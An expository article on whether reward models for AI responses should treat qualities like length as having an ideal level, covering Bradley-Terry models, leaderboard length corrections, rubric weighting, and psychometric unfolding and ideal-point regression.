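# Ideal-point and monotone models of response attributes such as length in reward learning

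## What it means for a quality to have a best level

Reward learning fits a statistical model to human judgements of AI responses so that the model can score new responses. Some of the qualities that people judge, such as length, come in degrees. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread dough needs to rest and gets three correct answers, of 50, 300 and 3,000 words. A rater prefers the 300-word answer to the 50-word one, which leaves out the reason, and also prefers it to the 3,000-word one, which is longer than the question needs. For this rater and this question, more length helps up to a point and then does harm, so length has a best level. It lies somewhere between 50 and 3,000 words, but three answers are not enough to place it more exactly.

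In many reward-learning models, and in many lists of what makes a response good, more of a quality such as length, formality, hedging or caution is always better or always worse. These models and lists cannot represent a rater who prefers an intermediate level. Models with a best level come from outside reward learning, in attitude measurement and the study of voting.

### How comparisons become a reward

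The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

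Raters compare responses because marking them is hard. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the point, a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better. The price of this convenience is that the data contain choices and no scores, so something has to connect the two. That something is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

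$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The log-odds of preferring A equal A's score minus B's. If the 300-word answer about dough scores 1.5 and the 50-word answer scores 0, the model predicts that the longer answer is preferred with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

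*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human choices would follow this curve. Every response has a single true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution instead gives a closely related model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927.

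Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. The reward model is typically itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and its training loss for each comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose the 300-word answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the 50-word one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between two rewards as its input.

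In the last step, the language model is trained to maximize the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the model it started as, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. The language model therefore learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, within the limits of the penalty. If the score is still rising at 3,000 words, training pushes responses towards that length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias, the tendency to score longer responses higher than their content warrants, among the standard limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models.

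### A line, a plateau and a peak

The Bradley-Terry formula does not restrict how scores depend on length. It allows scores of 0, 1.5 and 0.5 for the three answers about dough, and these scores reproduce the rater's choices. The restriction arises when someone writes the score as a function of an attribute, meaning a property of the response that comes in degrees.

Sun and colleagues compare two uses of the model. On a public leaderboard for chatbots, 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches each. With that much data, each chatbot can have its own score, and there is no need to specify what the score depends on. In reward learning, a response usually appears in only one comparison, and the purpose is to score responses that have appeared in none, so the score has to come from features of the response. In the simplest version, which goes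 back to Springall in 1973, the score is a weighted sum of those features.

A weighted sum that includes length cannot fit the rater in the example, because the weight on length must be positive to rank 300 words above 50 and negative to rank 300 above 3,000. A model can still be fitted to these choices. If its only feature is the logarithm of length, which spaces the three lengths roughly evenly, the best-fitting weight is slightly negative. The fitted model correctly favors the 300-word answer over the 3,000-word one, but with a probability of only 57%, and it wrongly favors the 50-word answer over the 300-word one, with a probability of 55%. It therefore scores the shortest answer highest, and someone reading only the coefficient would conclude that this rater mildly prefers short answers.

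The *utility* of a response is its score, or the part of its score that comes from one attribute. A model is *monotone* in an attribute if utility only rises, or only falls, as the attribute increases. Utility is *single-peaked* if it rises to one best level and then falls. The two slopes can have any shape, and one can be steeper than the other. A person's best level is their *ideal point*. An *ideal-point model* also assumes that utility falls with distance from the ideal point. In the usual versions, an answer 100 words too short is exactly as bad as one 100 words too long.

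The three candidate curves relate a response's utility to its length. The straight line rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of length. The plateau rises and then levels off, so beyond a certain length extra words neither raise nor lower utility. The peak rises and then falls. The table gives each curve the same utilities at 50 and 300 words and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict a rater's choices.

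| Curve | Utility at 50, 300 and 3,000 words | Chance of choosing 300 over 50 | Chance of choosing 300 over 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0, 1.5, 3.4 | 82% | 13% |
| Plateau | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 82% | 50% |
| Peak | 0, 1.5, 0.5 | 82% | 73% |

People often mistake a plateau for a peak because both express the idea that one can have enough of something, but only a peak implies that one can have too much. A plateau never comes down, so it is monotone in the loose sense that more never hurts. A rater whose curve levels off by 300 words is indifferent between an answer of 300 words and one of 3,000. A reward with a plateau stops pushing a language model towards longer answers, but only a reward with a peak pushes it to shorten an answer that is already far too long. A peak may have a flat top, for a rater who cannot tell 250 words from 400, as long as the curve falls on the far side.

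Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only recover the true reward up to a monotone transformation, because picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores. The word "monotone" can mislead here, because it describes how the model's scores relate to the true rewards and does not imply that scores rise with length. If the true reward is highest at 300 words, every order-preserving transformation of it is also highest at 300 words.

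Reinforcement learning also doesn't favour rewards that keep rising as a quality increases. Lambert's first teaching example is a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The designer knows that target and writes it into the reward by hand, whereas the target for responses to prompts has to be inferred from people's choices.

Temperature is also a stock example in psychology. In *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of the psychologist who did most to develop ideal-point models, Tversky (1992) contrasts it with money and pain. Everyone can be expected to want more money and less pain, whereas people normally prefer a middling temperature and disagree about which one. Coombs explained why peaks are so common by saying that "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". In the dough example, the first few hundred words contain most of what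 the reader wanted to know, and each further page is more tiresome than the last. When a benefit levels off and a drawback grows ever faster, their combined value rises and then falls.

Coombs and Avrunin, who devised this argument, also stated its limits. In a 1977 article, whose abstract is reprinted in *Publications of George Avrunin*, they derive single-peaked preference from such components. A peak is inevitable with one component and quite likely with two, but with three or more it "must be contrived". Length may involve more than two components, since a longer answer may bring more information, take more time to read, leave more room for error and give a greater show of effort. So the argument makes a single best length plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

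### Where the two traditions come from

In psychology, the idea predates Coombs. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), Thurstone proposed placing both people and statements of opinion on one scale, such as one running from extreme pacifism to extreme militarism. He reasoned that a person with pacifist leanings would endorse opinions within a certain range and reject both militarist opinions and those that were too pacifist. Agreement therefore peaks near the person's own position. In tests of ability, by contrast, a better mathematician is never less likely to solve a problem. Coombs later named models of this kind dominance models, which is the psychologist's term for monotone models. They became the norm in attitude measurement too, and *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (2018) attributes this largely to convenience, because Rensis Likert showed in 1932 that researchers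 could drop the middling statements and simply add up people's ratings of the rest. Coombs continued the ideal-point approach with a method called unfolding, which recovers ideal points from the order in which people rank things.

Political science reached the same idea through economics. Poole, in *The Evolving Influence of Psychometrics in Political Science*, traces it to a 1929 paper in which Harold Hotelling observed that two shops on one street both do best in the middle. The spatial model of voting replaces the street with a left–right scale and the shops with candidates or bills. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, give its general form, in which an option's utility is a decreasing function of its distance from the voter's ideal point, plus a random shock, so voters usually but not always choose the nearer option. Researchers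 estimate the ideal points from observed votes. They began with the US Congress and have since extended the method to courts, speeches, surveys and social media (Carroll 2023, *Ideal Point Estimation*).

This work and reward learning both include a random shock in their models of choice. The Bradley-Terry model describes how noisy choices depend on utilities, and an ideal-point model describes how utilities depend on attributes, so a researcher can use both. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) combines them by representing a user as an ideal point among the items and using a model based on Bradley-Terry for the user's noisy answers.

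Intuition is sometimes enough to decide whether an attribute should have a peak. Few people would complain that an answer was too accurate, but many would complain that one was too formal. Allowing for a peak in all the remaining cases is risky, even though a single-peaked curve includes the monotone one as a limiting case, where the peak lies beyond any level that occurs in practice. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* reports simulations by Carter and colleagues in which ideal-point scoring, applied to data from a monotone process, found curved relationships that did not exist. The data may also be insufficient to choose a form. All the curves in the table predict the same 82% for 50 words against 300, so a set of comparisons whose longest answer is 300 words provides no evidence about how raters would judge an answer of 3,000.

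## Finding where a reward model assumes that more is better

The Bradley-Terry model is monotone in a response's score, but the score can depend on length in any way. If a reward model cannot represent a best length, the cause is how the score was defined or the data used to fit it.

Even a tiny neural network can represent a peak. One with two hidden units can give an answer of $L$ words the utility

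$$u(L) = 1.93\,\max\left(0,\ \log_{10}\frac{L}{50}\right) - 2.93\,\max\left(0,\ \log_{10}\frac{L}{300}\right)$$

The first unit starts to rise at 50 words. The second starts at 300, and its negative weight is larger in size than the first unit's positive weight, so utility falls from there. The bread dough answers of 50, 300 and 3,000 words get utilities of 0, 1.5 and 0.5, the same as on the peaked curve. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss can find such weights, because the loss does not depend on how the network produces its scores.

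Real reward models are far more flexible than this. Sun and colleagues list splines (smooth curves joined from pieces) and neural networks among the score functions that statisticians have combined with the Bradley-Terry formula. For a plain neural network that takes a numerical representation of the prompt and response as input, they prove that the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true probabilities vary smoothly with the representation and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, but not that reward rises with any attribute. The guarantee covers length only if the representation carries information about it. It also applies only to the average error over comparisons like those in the training data, so it gives little assurance about lengths that the data leave out.

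### One coefficient for length

With a single coefficient on length or its logarithm, longer is always better or always worse. Two well-known chatbot leaderboards use such a coefficient less obviously, by applying it to a comparison of two lengths.

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 fixed instructions. A judge, itself a language model, compares each chatbot's responses with those of a baseline chatbot, and the chatbot's result is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length moves this number. When they told the baseline chatbot to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal responses, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices. The log-odds that chatbot $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction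 $x$ are

$$(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the difference in the chatbots' strength, and the last adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. Tanh runs from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, so extra length counts for less once the gap is large. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both responses had the same length. This narrowed the range for the baseline chatbot to 41.9–51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. Researchers still report this version of the win rate, for example in *SP^2DPO* (2026).

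Chatbot Arena has its own correction, which its operators describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds style features to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks the chatbots. For responses of $a$ and $b$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the length feature is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

LMSYS then normalizes it so that the coefficients of different features are comparable. Dividing by the sum reflects the idea that a gap of 20 tokens matters much less between long responses than between short ones. Before normalization, the feature is 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40. LMSYS treats headers, bold text and lists the same way, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and sentiment.

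Neither correction can represent an ideal length. AlpacaEval's depends only on the difference in length, so it gives 200 words against 100 the same value as 2,100 against 2,000. The Arena's depends only on the ratio, so it gives 200 against 100 the same value as 2,000 against 1,000. A rater whose ideal point is 300 words prefers the longer response in the 200-against-100 pair but the shorter one in the other two. In either system, a positive coefficient predicts the wrong preference for the long pair, and a negative one does so for the short pair.

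The problem doesn't depend on the choice of tanh. Suppose that some term $g(a-b)$ does come from a utility of length, so that $u(a)-u(b)=g(a-b)$ for all lengths. Take three responses of lengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and write $s=a-b$ and $t=b-c$. Then

$$g(s+t) = u(a)-u(c) = [u(a)-u(b)] + [u(b)-u(c)] = g(s)+g(t)$$

So $g$ must be additive. Lengths are whole numbers of words, so $g(n)=n\,g(1)$, and each further word changes utility by the same amount, however long the response already is. The utility is therefore linear in length and has no peak. The Arena's feature equals $\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln a-\ln b)\right)$, a function of the difference in log length. The same argument shows that a continuous term of that kind can only come from a utility that is linear in log length.

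Neither leaderboard's term comes from a utility of length. If three responses have lengths one standard deviation $s$ apart and the AlpacaEval coefficient is 1, the two adjacent comparisons add tanh(1) + tanh(1) = 1.52 to the log-odds, while comparing the longest directly with the shortest adds tanh(2) = 0.96. These totals would be equal if each response had its own score for length. The Arena's feature has a smaller discrepancy. For 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the adjacent comparisons add up to 0.67 and the direct comparison gives 0.60.

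AlpacaEval could model a preference that peaks at some length and still keep the properties Dubois and colleagues want. A chatbot should score 50% against itself, and swapping the two chatbots should turn a win rate of 30% into 70%. They note that any added term preserves these properties if it changes sign when the responses are swapped and is centered on zero. The difference $u(a)-u(b)$ meets both conditions even when $u$ is single-peaked, and it is also zero when the lengths are equal.

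### Are these terms being judged by the wrong standard?

In the designers' defense, they built these terms to adjust rankings, not to serve as rewards. AlpacaEval estimates the length term only to remove it. It also has a separate coefficient for each chatbot, so one that usually writes too much can get a negative coefficient while a terse one gets a positive coefficient. The adjustments also work as intended. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the Arena's method to an automatic benchmark. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the adjustment, but lowered it slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8, with the adjustment.

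The reply is weaker for the Arena, whose regression has one length coefficient for all chatbots. If voters punish excess about as often as they reward extra detail, that coefficient is near zero and the adjustment does almost nothing. A chatbot that tends to write answers of the right length then keeps that advantage in its measured strength. This is a mistake only if choosing the right length isn't part of a chatbot's skill, and LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

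The reply fails once someone uses the method in training, which Dubois and colleagues encourage others to try. Without the length term, the reward has nothing that favors a 300-word response over a 3,000-word one for its length, and with the term, it either always favors longer responses or always favors shorter ones on length.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, raise an objection that applies even to rankings. Estimating how a chatbot would do at the baseline's length requires examples of its responses that are shorter than the baseline's and examples that are longer, a requirement statisticians call positivity. If a chatbot always writes more than the baseline, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the length term. They suspect that this happened to one of their own models, whose responses had grown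 by 1,883 characters on average. The model gained 7.0 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but at most 2.5 and 5.1 points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose questions have known answers. This gap is only weak evidence for their suspicion, which they did not test, because the two benchmarks measure different things.

Dubois and colleagues' attack on their own method gives firmer evidence that such estimates can be badly wrong. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

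### Weighted sums of attribute scores

Many reward models score several qualities separately and then combine the scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding or averaging as the default when a judge model scores a response against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The weights on the criteria may come from the rubric's designers, preference data or adjustments during training. Whatever its source, a fixed positive weight makes a higher score on that criterion better, no matter how high the score already is.

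Most nonlinear alternatives also assume that more is better. Some systems turn each score into a yes or no, and others into a probability. Fan and colleagues propose clipping extreme scores so that one criterion cannot dominate the total. Clipping makes a criterion's contribution level off at high scores, but none of these methods makes it fall again.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) shows the difference between linear and monotone models especially clearly. It models how reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, turned their scores on separate criteria into an overall rating. The model has to be monotone, and an adjustable penalty pulls it towards a weighted sum. It predicted held-out ratings best without the penalty and worst when it was fully linear, so the reviewers were not using a weighted sum, and the effect of one criterion depended on the others. But the model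 could not represent peaks, so its accuracy is not evidence that reviewers always wanted more of everything.

A weighted sum can still produce a peak in length if the rubric rewards useful content that longer answers tend to include and penalizes unnecessary content. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes rubrics with positive weights for desirable events and negative weights for violations. Suppose a rubric for the dough question gives one point for explaining why dough rests and subtracts one for material the question doesn't call for. The 50-word answer leaves out the reason and scores 0. The 300-word answer gives the reason and scores 1. The 3,000-word answer also gives the reason but adds unnecessary material, so it scores 0. The reward is monotone in each criterion and single-peaked in length, much like the network with two hidden units.

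### What the top mark means

Whether a weighted sum favors longer responses also depends on what the marks measure. A mark for length can record an amount, from very short to very long, or suitability, from badly judged to just right. A positive weight on amount always rewards extra length, but a positive weight on suitability favors the length that the person or model giving the marks considers best.

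Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a model of the second kind in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They train a language model on 95,017 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, then freeze it. Two other language models score 20,000 responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. Five small linear models learn to predict the average of the two models' scores from the frozen model's internal representation, and the reward is the mean of the five predictions. Raising the predicted score on any quality by one point therefore adds 0.2 to the reward, whether the score goes from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 5.

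The wording of the criteria implies a best level. A clarity criterion favors a response that is "concise relative to the request", and a coverage criterion favors "appropriate breadth" over "impractical overloading". A teacher that follows these instructions should mark down both the 50-word and the 3,000-word answer about dough. The reward can then peak at an intermediate length even though it rises with the score on each criterion.

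With this solution, a low mark doesn't show whether a response was too short or too long, and the best length is whichever one the teacher models rate as suitable. Wang and colleagues compared the final reward with human judgement on 1,000 pairs of responses from educational apps, and the larger version of their model agreed with professional teachers' choices 64.4% of the time. But those choices cover overall preference, not the five qualities. In another test, they edited 200 responses to make each quality worse in turn, and the matching score always fell the most. Because each quality had only one worsened version, this test can't show whether a score falls on both sides of a best level.

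Letting the weights vary with the prompt helps only partly. ArmoRM, an older model that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, sets its attribute weights according to the prompt, so detail could count for more in a tutorial than in a reply to a yes-or-no question. For any single prompt, though, the reward is still linear in each attribute's score.

### Why a positive correlation proves little

A multi-attribute model can also assume that its attribute scores go up with overall preference. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network to output both a Bradley-Terry score and a set of attribute scores, including one for verbosity. One version of their reward is the unweighted mean of the attribute scores. If a higher verbosity score means more text, that version rewards extra text at a constant rate.

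They also prove a theorem that links the two outputs. Under certain conditions, the mean attribute score $r_m$ of any response satisfies

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

where $r_s$ is its Bradley-Terry score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. One condition is that the attribute scores correlate positively with preference, which ensures that $c$ is not negative. In their notation the condition is $\mathbf{1}^\top\alpha \ge 0$, with $\alpha = \mu_S^\top \Sigma_M^{-1} C_M$. Here $\mu_S$ is the average difference in the network's internal features between chosen and rejected responses, and $\Sigma_M^{-1}C_M$ holds the least-squares weights for predicting attribute scores from those features. Each entry of $\alpha$ is therefore the average lead of chosen over rejected responses on one predicted attribute, and the condition is that these leads add up to at least zero.

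Zhang and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that chosen responses should normally have higher total scores than rejected ones. That is plausible for the total, but a response can have a higher total while scoring lower on one attribute. Even when chosen responses score higher on an attribute on average, it doesn't follow that more of it is better. If the rater in the dough example judges ten pairs, choosing 300 words over 50 in eight and 300 words over 3,000 in two, the chosen answers are longer by an average of 0.42 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, although the rater never wants more than 300 words. For the same rater, a different mix of four pairs of the first kind and six of the second gives an average of −0.29.

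The training experiments in the same paper cannot settle the question either, because Zhang and colleagues measure success with a second reward model, which other researchers fitted to preference data. If both models overvalue length, the results will not show the error.

### Data and inputs that stop too early

Comparisons between responses of up to 300 words can fit both a reward that keeps rising with length and one that starts to fall somewhere beyond 300 words, so even a flexible model can end up monotone in practice. In the network with two hidden units, the second unit outputs zero for every response of up to 300 words. If its weight starts at zero, training on these responses won't change it, and the network scores the 3,000-word answer at 3.4 and the 300-word answer at 1.5. Larger networks extrapolate less predictably.

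Limits on input length have a related effect. Wang and colleagues' model takes in at most 4,096 tokens of prompt and response together, keeping the first 512 and last 3,584 tokens of longer texts. Responses of 6,000 and 12,000 tokens therefore reach the model at the same length. The cut in the middle may affect the score, but the difference in length cannot, so any penalty for length itself stops growing at the limit.

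### A checklist for auditing a model

1. Write out how the attribute enters the score. If it enters once, with one coefficient, the model is monotone in it, with or without a logarithm.
2. Read the definition of the top mark for each attribute score. Check whether it stands for the largest amount or the most suitable one.
3. Check the sign of each weight, and whether the weight depends on nothing, on the prompt or on the response itself. Only in the last case can the reward for one prompt rise and then fall in that attribute's score.
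4. If a term compares two responses, try it on three lengths. Unless the values for the two steps add up to the value for the direct comparison, the term doesn't come from any utility of length.
5. Count the training comparisons in which both responses are longer than any plausible best length. Compare the longest of them with the model's input limit.
6. Score the same content at several lengths, from too short to far too long, and plot the results. Two lengths per answer show a slope, and it takes at least three to show a peak.

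## Writing an ideal-point model for pairwise comparisons

To give a reward model an ideal length, we need to specify how utility falls on either side of that length and how utility leads to choices. The oldest ideal-point model uses a very simple rule for each, with no noise.

### Folding the line

Coombs introduced unfolding in 1950 and developed it in a book in 1964. Each item has a position on a line, each rater has an ideal point on the same line, and a rater who is offered two items chooses the nearer one. Folding the line at a rater's ideal point lays one half over the other, and reading outwards from the fold gives the rater's ranking of all the items. The method is called unfolding because a researcher sees only the rankings and has to work backwards to the line.

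Four answers about bread dough might be 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 words long. A rater's choice between any two of them depends only on which side of their midpoint the rater's ideal point lies. The six pairs have six midpoints, which divide the length scale into seven regions. As the ideal point moves from left to right, two neighbors in the ranking swap places each time it passes a midpoint, as Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004) explain in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*.

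| Ideal point, in words | Ranking, best first | Pair that swaps at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 100, 300, 600, 1,000 | 100 and 300 |
| 200 to 350 | 300, 100, 600, 1,000 | 100 and 600 |
| 350 to 450 | 300, 600, 100, 1,000 | 300 and 600 |
| 450 to 550 | 600, 300, 100, 1,000 | 100 and 1,000 |
| 550 to 650 | 600, 300, 1,000, 100 | 300 and 1,000 |
| 650 to 800 | 600, 1,000, 300, 100 | 600 and 1,000 |
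| Above 800 | 1,000, 600, 300, 100 | |

In general, $m$ items have $m(m-1)/2$ midpoints. If no two midpoints coincide, only $m(m-1)/2+1$ of the $m!$ rankings can occur. That is 7 of 24 for four items and 29 of 40,320 for eight.

Of the 17 rankings missing from the table, 16 fit no single-peaked curve, because they put some length below both a shorter one and a longer one. The other ranking is 300, 600, 1,000, 100, which does fit one. A rater with this ranking has a best length but doesn't judge answers by their distance from it in words, because preferring 300 words to 600 requires an ideal point below 450, and preferring 1,000 to 100 requires one above 550.

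A different spacing of the answers would allow that ranking. Kamiya and colleagues note that if a researcher knows the order of $m$ items along the line but not the distances between them, $2^{m-1}$ rankings are possible. For four items that makes eight, the seven in the table and this one.

Rankings can reveal how far apart items are in people's minds. The Personality Project's *A Theory of Data* illustrates this with preferences for number of children. Someone who prefers two children to three has an ideal point to the left of the midpoint between two and three. If the same person prefers five children to none, the ideal point is also to the right of the midpoint between none and five. Both can be true only if the step from none to two feels larger than the step from three to five.

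Inferring the items' order and spacing from people's rankings soon becomes laborious as the number of items grows. Four items in a known order can produce two sets of rankings, depending on their spacing, but seven can produce 4,680 and eight can produce 229,386. *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences* (Andrich, 1995) describes the analysis as extremely complex for more than four items, even when the data contain no noise.

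### Where to put the noise

Real choices contain noise, but Coombs's rule allows for none. Under the rule, a rater whose ideal point is 300 words always chooses 100 words over 600, so a single choice of 600 contradicts the model. Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, calls this a major drawback and expects a deterministic model to fit people's choices poorly.

Later models put the noise in different places. Schönemann and Wang (1972) combine unfolding with the Bradley-Terry model in *An Individual Difference Model for the Multidimensional Analysis of Preference Data*. Zinnes and Griggs (1974) assume that people perceive both their ideal point and the items' positions with some error. In *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987) keep the positions fixed and add a normally distributed error to each item's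 squared distance from the ideal point. They also describe a "wandering" ideal point that shifts from one choice to the next.

Where a model places the noise affects which preference probabilities it allows. Suppose a rater prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add up, so the rater must prefer A to C about 90% of the time. A model with a wandering ideal point requires only that the last figure be at least 70%. However, DeSarbo and colleagues point out that the wandering model needs repeated sets of comparisons from each consumer to estimate more than one ideal point. Bradley-Terry noise is more practical for reward learning, where a response usually appears in a single comparison, and it fits the training loss that developers already use.

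### The midpoint rule

Let $x$ be the length of a response, $t$ the ideal point and $w$ a positive weight that sets how quickly utility falls. The standard choice of curve is

$$u(x) = -w(x-t)^2$$

For responses of lengths $a$ and $b$ with midpoint $m=(a+b)/2$, the Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds of preferring $a$ equal to the difference in utility:

$$\log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} = w\left[(b-t)^2-(a-t)^2\right] = w(a-b)(2t-a-b) = 2w(a-b)(t-m)$$

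The sign follows Coombs's rule. The longer response is more likely to be chosen if the ideal point is above the midpoint of the two lengths, and the shorter one if it is below. The probability moves further from 50% as the lengths grow further apart and as their midpoint moves away from the ideal point. With $w=1$, this is a model Andrich proposed in 1989, which Brown classifies as combining a Bradley-Terry rule for choices with an ideal-point rule for utilities.

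Suppose a rater's ideal point is 300 words, so $t=3$ with length in hundreds of words, and $w=0.25$. For 200 words against 100, the midpoint is 1.5 and the log-odds are $2 \times 0.25 \times 1 \times (3 - 1.5) = 0.75$, so the probability that the rater prefers the 200-word response is 0.68. The table compares this model with a straight line fitted to that pair alone, which has a slope of 0.75 per hundred words.

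| Comparison | Midpoint, in words | Log-odds, ideal-point model | Probability, ideal-point model | Probability, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 over 100 | 150 | 0.75 | 68% | 68% |
| 400 over 200 | 300 | 0 | 50% | 82% |
| 500 over 300 | 400 | −1 | 27% | 82% |
| 800 over 400 | 600 | −6 | 0.2% | 95% |

The line exactly reproduces the pair it was fitted to but is badly wrong for longer answers. It gives an 800-word answer a 95% chance of beating a 400-word one, but this rater would choose the 800-word answer less than once in 400 comparisons. The error can't be detected from the pair of 200 and 100 words alone, because many combinations of $w$ and $t$ also give log-odds of 0.75 for that pair. Locating the peak requires some pairs whose midpoint is below it and others whose midpoint is above it.

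This is still a Bradley-Terry model, since each response has its own utility and only differences in utility matter. It also passes the test that the two leaderboards' length terms failed, because the log-odds for 200 over 100 and for 400 over 200 add up to 0.75, the same as the log-odds for 400 over 100.

In a full reward model, length would be one part of the score. If $c(A)$ and $c(B)$ are the scores that two responses get for everything else, the log-odds of preferring A become

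$$c(A)-c(B)+2w(a-b)(t-m)$$

When the lengths are equally far from the ideal point, the rest of the content decides.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) presents the ideal-point model as another way to view reward learning. It also shows that one can read an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward as an ideal-point model by letting differences in reward stand in for differences in distance. One version of the paper's own reward uses squared distance in a space that a neural network learns. An ideal point in that space is a list of learned coordinates, so it doesn't directly give a best number of words.

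### What squaring the distance assumes

If a noisy model used plain distance, as Coombs did, the choice between two answers that are both too long would depend only on the difference in their lengths. With an ideal point of 300 words, a rater would favor 400 words over 500 as strongly as 900 over 1,000. From such choices, we could infer that the ideal point is below both answers, but not how far below. Brown reports that the psychometrician Yoshio Takane worried about this narrow range of informative comparisons. He favored squared distance because it made the algebra easier and fit the data slightly better.

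With squared distance, the rater in the example prefers 400 words to 500 with probability 68% and 900 words to 1,000 with probability 96%, because each additional hundred words counts against a response more than the previous hundred. Near the peak, small differences in length hardly matter, and the rater chooses 300 words over 350 only 52% of the time.

The same property leads to implausible predictions far from the peak. The model predicts that this rater would choose a 3,000-word response over a 2,900-word one about once in 570,000 comparisons, although few people could tell the two lengths apart. Political scientists sometimes use curves with flatter tails to reduce this problem, and measuring length on a different scale also helps.

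### Fitting the model with logistic regression

The formula looks nonlinear because $w$ multiplies $t$, but multiplying it out gives

$$2w(a-b)(t-m) = 2wt\,(a-b) - w\,(a^2-b^2)$$

So the log-odds are a weighted sum of two known quantities, the difference in length and the difference in squared length. An ordinary logistic regression on these two columns estimates $\beta_1=2wt$ and $\beta_2=-w$, and the ideal point is

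$$t = -\frac{\beta_1}{2\beta_2}$$

In the example, $\beta_1=1.5$ and $\beta_2=-0.25$, which gives $t=3$, or 300 words. *Two logit models for external analysis of preferences* (Cooper and Nakanishi, 1983) derives this regression for groups of people whose choices on each pair have been tallied. The outcome is the log of the ratio between the two counts, and pairs with a less reliable log ratio get less weight. Logistic regression is the equivalent for single choices.

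One of Cooper and Nakanishi's two examples uses data from an earlier experiment in which 25 people tasted pairs of canned green beans, in both orders, with different amounts of salt and sugar in the brine. The example uses 16 of the samples, which covered four levels of each ingredient, numbered 1 to 4. A straight-line model explained 24% of the variance in the log-odds, and an ideal-point model explained 40%. The estimated ideal was 3.22 for salt and 2.11 for sugar, close to the 3.27 and 2.39 that other researchers obtained by fitting a curved surface.

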